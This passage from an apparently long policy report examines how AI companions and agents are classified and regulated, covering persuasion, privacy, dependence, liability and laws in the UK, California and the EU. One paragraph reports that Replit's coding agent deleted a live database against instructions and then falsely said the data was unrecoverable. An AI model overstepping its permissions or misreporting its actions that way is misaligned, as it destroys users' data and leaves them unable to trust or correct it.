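The researchers also rated their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, because the agents could carry out well-defined parts of a task but didn't reliably recognise when to hand control to a person. This rating describes the weakness better than either label would.

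*The AI Agent Index* (2025) takes a similar approach to a whole market. It selects systems that have a combination of properties to a significant degree, such as being able to reach a goal without precise instructions on how, instead of choosing between existing definitions. This approach is harder to sustain in an index than in a study of a few systems, because someone has to decide whether to include each product. Staufer and colleagues' later index deals with this by setting fixed entry requirements.

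## What the classification changes in risk and law

Classifying an AI companion as an agent can change which rules its maker has to follow. The harm a system can do to its users depends on whether it converses, personalises or acts, not on what it is called.

### The harms that each feature makes possible

A system that converses with people can influence what they believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people took part, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversing with a model changed people's opinions about 40 to 50% more than reading a short message written by the model. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

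Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. A chatbot that has no information about its user can therefore still be persuasive, so a law that only restricted the use of personal data would leave much of the risk of manipulation in place. The experiments didn't test what happens when someone confides in the same companion for months.

Personalisation creates a privacy risk because a system needs information about someone to adapt to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the case of Replika, which Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned in 2023 over breaches of data protection law and risks to children and vulnerable people. The authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. The institute also warns that an assistant could use what it learns about people to nudge them towards purchases that aren't in their interests.

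It is harder to show that personalisation causes dependence. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, according to the news report *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. About 4% did so daily. *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* reports that the institute also looked at an online forum about AI companions, which had more than two million members. When the companion service CharacterAI went down, many people posted about anxiety, depression and restlessness.

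These posts suggest that some people depend on their companions, but the people who post during an outage are probably among the most enthusiastic users. An outage also takes away both the conversation and the companion's knowledge of the user. To separate their effects, researchers could compare a companion that remembers its users with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

A system that acts autonomously can carry out a mistake before anyone can check it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when, he reported, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then generated a message that the data was unrecoverable, which turned out to be false. The deletion was possible because the agent had access to the live database, but the false message was a separate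 harm that depended on the agent's ability to converse.

A system that doesn't converse with people can do even more damage. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Because the software couldn't converse, it couldn't mislead people about what it was doing, but it also couldn't ask them to confirm that they wanted so many orders sent.

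The table compares a companion that only talks with the silent restocking program described earlier.

| Harm | Talk-only companion | Silent purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Talking someone into a false belief | Possible | Avoided |
| Emotional dependence | Possible | Avoided, though the shop may come to rely on it |
| Loss of privacy | Possible, since users confide in it | Unlikely if it stores only stock records, but possible if it buys for a household |
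| Spending money or changing records without approval | Avoided, unless the user acts on its advice | Possible |
| Many wrong actions before anyone notices | Avoided, though it can give many users the same bad advice | Possible |

The companion isn't necessarily the safer of the two, because a conversation can contribute to a death without the system using any tools. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice about it from ChatGPT.

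Some risks arise only when a system has several of these features. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, describes "choice outsourcing", in which people leave comparisons and purchases to an agent. Firms may then compete to be chosen by the agent instead of offering the best price or quality. An agent that also converses can assure a customer that a poor deal is a good one. If the agent compares products, accepts the terms and pays almost at once, the customer may have no time to object.

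### Gaps in the law of England and Wales

The Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO used their four hypothetical products to test how well existing law would protect people from harms like these. MLex dates the analysis to 1 December 2025.

| Product | What goes wrong | Harms examined |
|---|---|---|
| Mental wellbeing assistant | It misses signs that its user is getting worse | Psychological harm, emotional dependence and social withdrawal |
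| Personal assistant | It makes purchases and investments that don't serve its user's interests | Financial loss and less control over one's own choices |
| Legal advice assistant | It gives wrong advice about housing or benefits claims | Loss of income or entitlements |
| Companion | It gradually reinforces an ideology | Political manipulation and distorted opinions |

The analysis found significant gaps in all four cases. Smakman gives six reasons:

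- The UK has no law specifically about AI, so people have to rely on general laws, such as data protection law, and on rules for particular sectors.
- Some of the stronger protections apply only if a product meets a threshold, such as being a medical device.
- Users can find out in general terms how a company processes their data, but not how an assistant operated in their case, so they may lack evidence for a claim.
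- Users often have to prove that a developer didn't take enough care, but it is unclear how much care the law requires for such a new product.
- Users have to notice the problem themselves, which is harder once they trust the assistant. Relying on it too much may also weaken their case.
- Emotional harm and changes in opinion don't fit existing legal rules well, and the legal status of an assistant's "decisions" is unclear.

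The problems with evidence and the standard of care arise whether or not a system converses. A shop owner whose AI purchasing agent ordered too much stock could also struggle to show what went wrong inside the agent, or what a careful developer would have done. The problems with trust and emotional harm mostly concern systems that converse.

A product's classification can decide which protections apply, as it does with medical devices. Software counts as a medical device in the UK only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Suppose two companies sell identical chatbots that discuss anxiety. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for anxiety disorders, and the other advertises "emotional support". The first is likely to be a medical device, while Smakman considers the second unlikely to be one, even if a user with an anxiety disorder would have the same conversations with both.

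A maker can't always avoid the rules by describing its product carefully. The law firm Mills & Reeve, writing about software that takes notes during medical appointments, advises manufacturers to consider how their product is presented, configured and used, and to reconsider whenever they add functions. But a threshold based on intended purpose still misses products that people use in ways their makers didn't intend. *AI and mental healthcare* (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025), a briefing for the UK Parliament, distinguishes tools for the National Health Service from wellbeing apps, which face less regulation, and from general-purpose apps that people also use for their mental health. In the AI Security Institute's survey, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses.

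Gabriel and colleagues' functional definition of an assistant could cause a similar problem if legislators adopted it. Researchers have little reason to misdescribe what a product does, but a company could avoid a costly duty by describing its product's function narrowly.

The four cases are hypothetical, so the analysis predicts how courts would apply the law. It is compatible with the view of the regulators in DRCF that existing UK law already covers AI agents, because a company can have a legal duty that its users can't prove it broke.

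British law has also changed since the analysis. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that Acts passed in 2026 gave the government powers to make further rules on chatbots, particularly for children. The government had to publish a progress report before 29 July 2026 and make regulations within 12 months of that report. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, also has a pending project on product liability that will partly cover AI (Law Commission, 2025).

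### Rules triggered by conversation or relationship

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" through human-like conversation. Unlike the medical-device threshold, this test depends on what a system can do, so a company couldn't avoid the law just by calling its companion a study aid. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

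Under the California Legislature's text, a company that offers a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is. The company must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and that procedure must include referring users in crisis to a helpline. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

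California's law could cover much more than products sold as companions. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* notes that its definition is broad. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, so a general-purpose assistant that both drafts reports and comforts its user might not be exempt. New York's law is slightly narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the New York definition mentions keeping a user's history, which is personalisation, and starting conversations unprompted, which is a form of initiative. California's definition focuses on the relationship.

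California passed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. California laws normally take effect no earlier than the following January, so SB 243 probably still set the main duties in December 2026.

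Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has a broader rule about conversation, which covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty covers customer-service bots as well as companions, whether or not they remember the user.

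Disclosure does little for someone who already knows that a companion is artificial and depends on it anyway. The Act also regulates emotion recognition, but the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) notes that those rules cover only biometric data. They could apply to a system that infers sadness from a person's face, but would not apply to a companion that infers it from their messages.

### Rules and guidance triggered by autonomy

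Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven official and academic frameworks in *Mind the Gap* and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act, for example, covers agents as AI systems without defining them separately. It describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy".

British regulators' publications on agents include research on agents and consumers, and guidance for businesses on following consumer law when using agents, both from the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Digital Watch's summary of a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF paper, which isn't regulatory policy, defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It adds that looking up information isn't enough to make a system an agent, because an agent uses what it finds to plan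 and complete a task in several steps.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has published a report, which isn't formal guidance, focusing on systems that can "autonomously pursue goals", adapt to new situations and show some capacity for reasoning. It excludes chatbots without external tools, as well as agents that perform one specific task and can't learn new approaches. The report gives automatic stock ordering as an example of an agent in the traditional computing sense, but a simple restocking program would fall outside its scope.

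Singapore's government published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to decide which actions need a person's approval.

Some binding rules depend on autonomy, but they apply to the decisions a system makes, whether or not it is an agent. The FCA's rules on algorithmic trading are one example. UK data protection law also has special rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The DRCF stresses that having someone present isn't enough if they can't really intervene. Since 5 February 2026, data protection law has allowed such decisions more widely, as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

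California's legislators took a similar approach to employment in SB 947, which would ban employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relied primarily on software, a person would have to corroborate the result. These rules would apply equally to an agent that investigated an employee for a week and to a formula that calculated a score in a second. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026.

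### How the rules treat a companion and a purchasing agent

The table shows how these rules and papers apply to the talk-only companion and the restocking program. Its answers follow from the published definitions and are not rulings by courts or regulators.

| Rule or paper | Talk-only companion | Silent purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (binding) | Covered | Not covered: it has no natural-language interface |
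| EU duty to disclose AI (binding) | Covered, unless it is obvious that it is AI | Not covered if it deals only with suppliers' software |
| UK rules on automated decisions (binding) | Usually not covered: a reply isn't normally a decision with legal effects | Not covered when it buys stock |
| ICO report (not guidance) | Outside its scope: no external tools | Outside its scope if it does one task and can't learn |
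| DRCF paper (not policy) | Outside its definition: it only generates responses | Within its definition |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Probably outside its scope | Probably within its scope if it plans its own steps |

None of the binding rules in the table normally covers the purchasing agent. This matters less because the agent can't befriend a child and ordinary contract law applies to its purchases. But a specific duty to set a spending limit or keep a log of its orders would have to come from elsewhere, such as the shop's contract with the developer.

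The law that applies to the companion depends much more on where its user lives. California requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age, while the EU's disclosure duty only requires that people know they are talking to an AI. An adult in England who came to depend on the companion would have to rely on general laws, which have the gaps that Smakman describes.

Small changes to what the purchasing agent does could make other rules apply, even if its goal were still to keep the shop in stock. The UK rules on automated decisions might cover it if it also decided which customers could buy on credit, and the EU disclosure duty might apply if it answered a supplier's employee by email in plain English.

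### Whether acting on someone's behalf makes software a legal agent

The restocking program buys goods on the shop's behalf, but it isn't an agent in law, because it isn't a legal person. This changes who can be held responsible when something goes wrong.

Suppose a shop owner limits a program to ordering 50 boxes and it orders 500. If a human buyer had done this, the shop might still have to pay, because it had led the supplier to believe that the buyer had authority to place the order. The shop could then try to recover the loss from the buyer. With software, a court would probably treat the order as the shop's own. The owner couldn't sue the program, but might have a claim against its developer.

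Courts have already ruled on surprising deals made by software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. A fault on Quoine's platform had triggered extreme prices that B2C2's programmer had set as a fallback. Quoine reversed the trades and argued they were a mistake. The majority treated the programs as following fixed instructions, so it looked at what the programmer had known or believed when writing them, and ruled against Quoine.

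This approach is harder to apply to a system that works out its own steps, because its programmer may never have considered the deal it makes. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that scholars increasingly question whether laws designed for human agency and deterministic causes can deal with such systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) describes similar uncertainty in German law about whether contracts that autonomous bots enter into are valid, and suggests that the obligations may fall on the human user.

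Organisations can also be responsible for software that only provides information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which respondents to DRCF's call for views cite, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and in 2024 awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The result didn't depend on whether the chatbot was an agent in the computer-science sense.

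British regulators take the same view and would not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's summary of their paper. Dividing responsibility among the companies involved can still be difficult. One may supply the model, another may connect it to tools, and a third may offer the product to customers. An error may result from decisions by all three.

Agency law can still be useful even if software isn't classified as a legal agent. Kolt uses it to identify problems with delegating work to AI: people may know less than the system does, give it discretion and be unsure of its loyalty. A human buyer normally has a duty not to take secret payments from suppliers. The restocking program can't have that duty, so if its developer took payments to favour one supplier, the owner would need a contract or a law that put a similar duty on the developer.

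### Regulating by feature or by category

Companies in the DRCF's discussions opposed a simple division between agentic and non-agentic systems. They wanted duties to depend on what a system does, how much autonomy it has and the risk it poses in context. The companies have an interest in how strict the rules are, but their argument doesn't depend on that. *Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, gives the example of a customer-support agent that summarises requests for help. Summarising may carry little risk, but the legal position is very different if the same agent can refuse refunds or explain customers' cancellation rights.

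British law already divides oversight of AI assistants partly by risk. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes a shopping assistant that could involve four regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office would look at automated decisions about credit, the Financial Conduct Authority at financial products, the communications regulator Ofcom at searches of other websites, and the Competition and Markets Authority at whether the assistant steered customers away from competitors. Each regulator can deal with the risk it understands best, but none has a complete view of the product.

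A badly chosen legal category can fail to protect the people it is meant for. In June 2026, the UK government announced plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that the ban focuses on the wrong danger, because teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. A teenager could become just as dependent on a homework assistant that the ban didn't cover.

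Categories have practical advantages. A parent can understand a rule about companion chatbots without knowing whether a product has long-term memory, and a small company can find out whether the rule applies without hiring someone to measure autonomy. The companies that opposed a binary label also told the DRCF that smaller firms need clarity about data protection rules. Clear categories are especially important when each violation could cost $1,000.

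Degrees of autonomy are also difficult to use in law. Osmond and Jego warn that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the most autonomous systems, less autonomous ones that can already plan and act could escape the rules. They argue that autonomy isn't a matter of degree, and that the important question is whether a system runs in a loop with access to tools. This overlooks how much the user's role can vary, since a system that requests approval before every action can run the same loop as one that never does. But it suggests a test that regulators could apply without a scale of autonomy.

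Legislators could therefore base separate sets of duties on whether a system converses with the public, whether it keeps information about individuals between sessions, and whether it can spend money or change records without someone approving each action. The companion with a memory would have the first two sets of duties, and the restocking program would have only the third. A booking assistant that remembered its user and paid deposits without asking would have all three. Each duty would address a risk that the product creates, and a company could tell which duties apply from its own technical records.

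Separate duties could still miss harms that come from a combination of features. Suppose a companion can buy gifts only if its user approves each one. That would normally protect the user from unwanted purchases, but a lonely user may approve whatever the companion suggests after it has spent months earning their trust. The law might then need an additional rule for systems that both form relationships and sell things, such as a waiting period before a purchase or an approval screen the companion can't influence.
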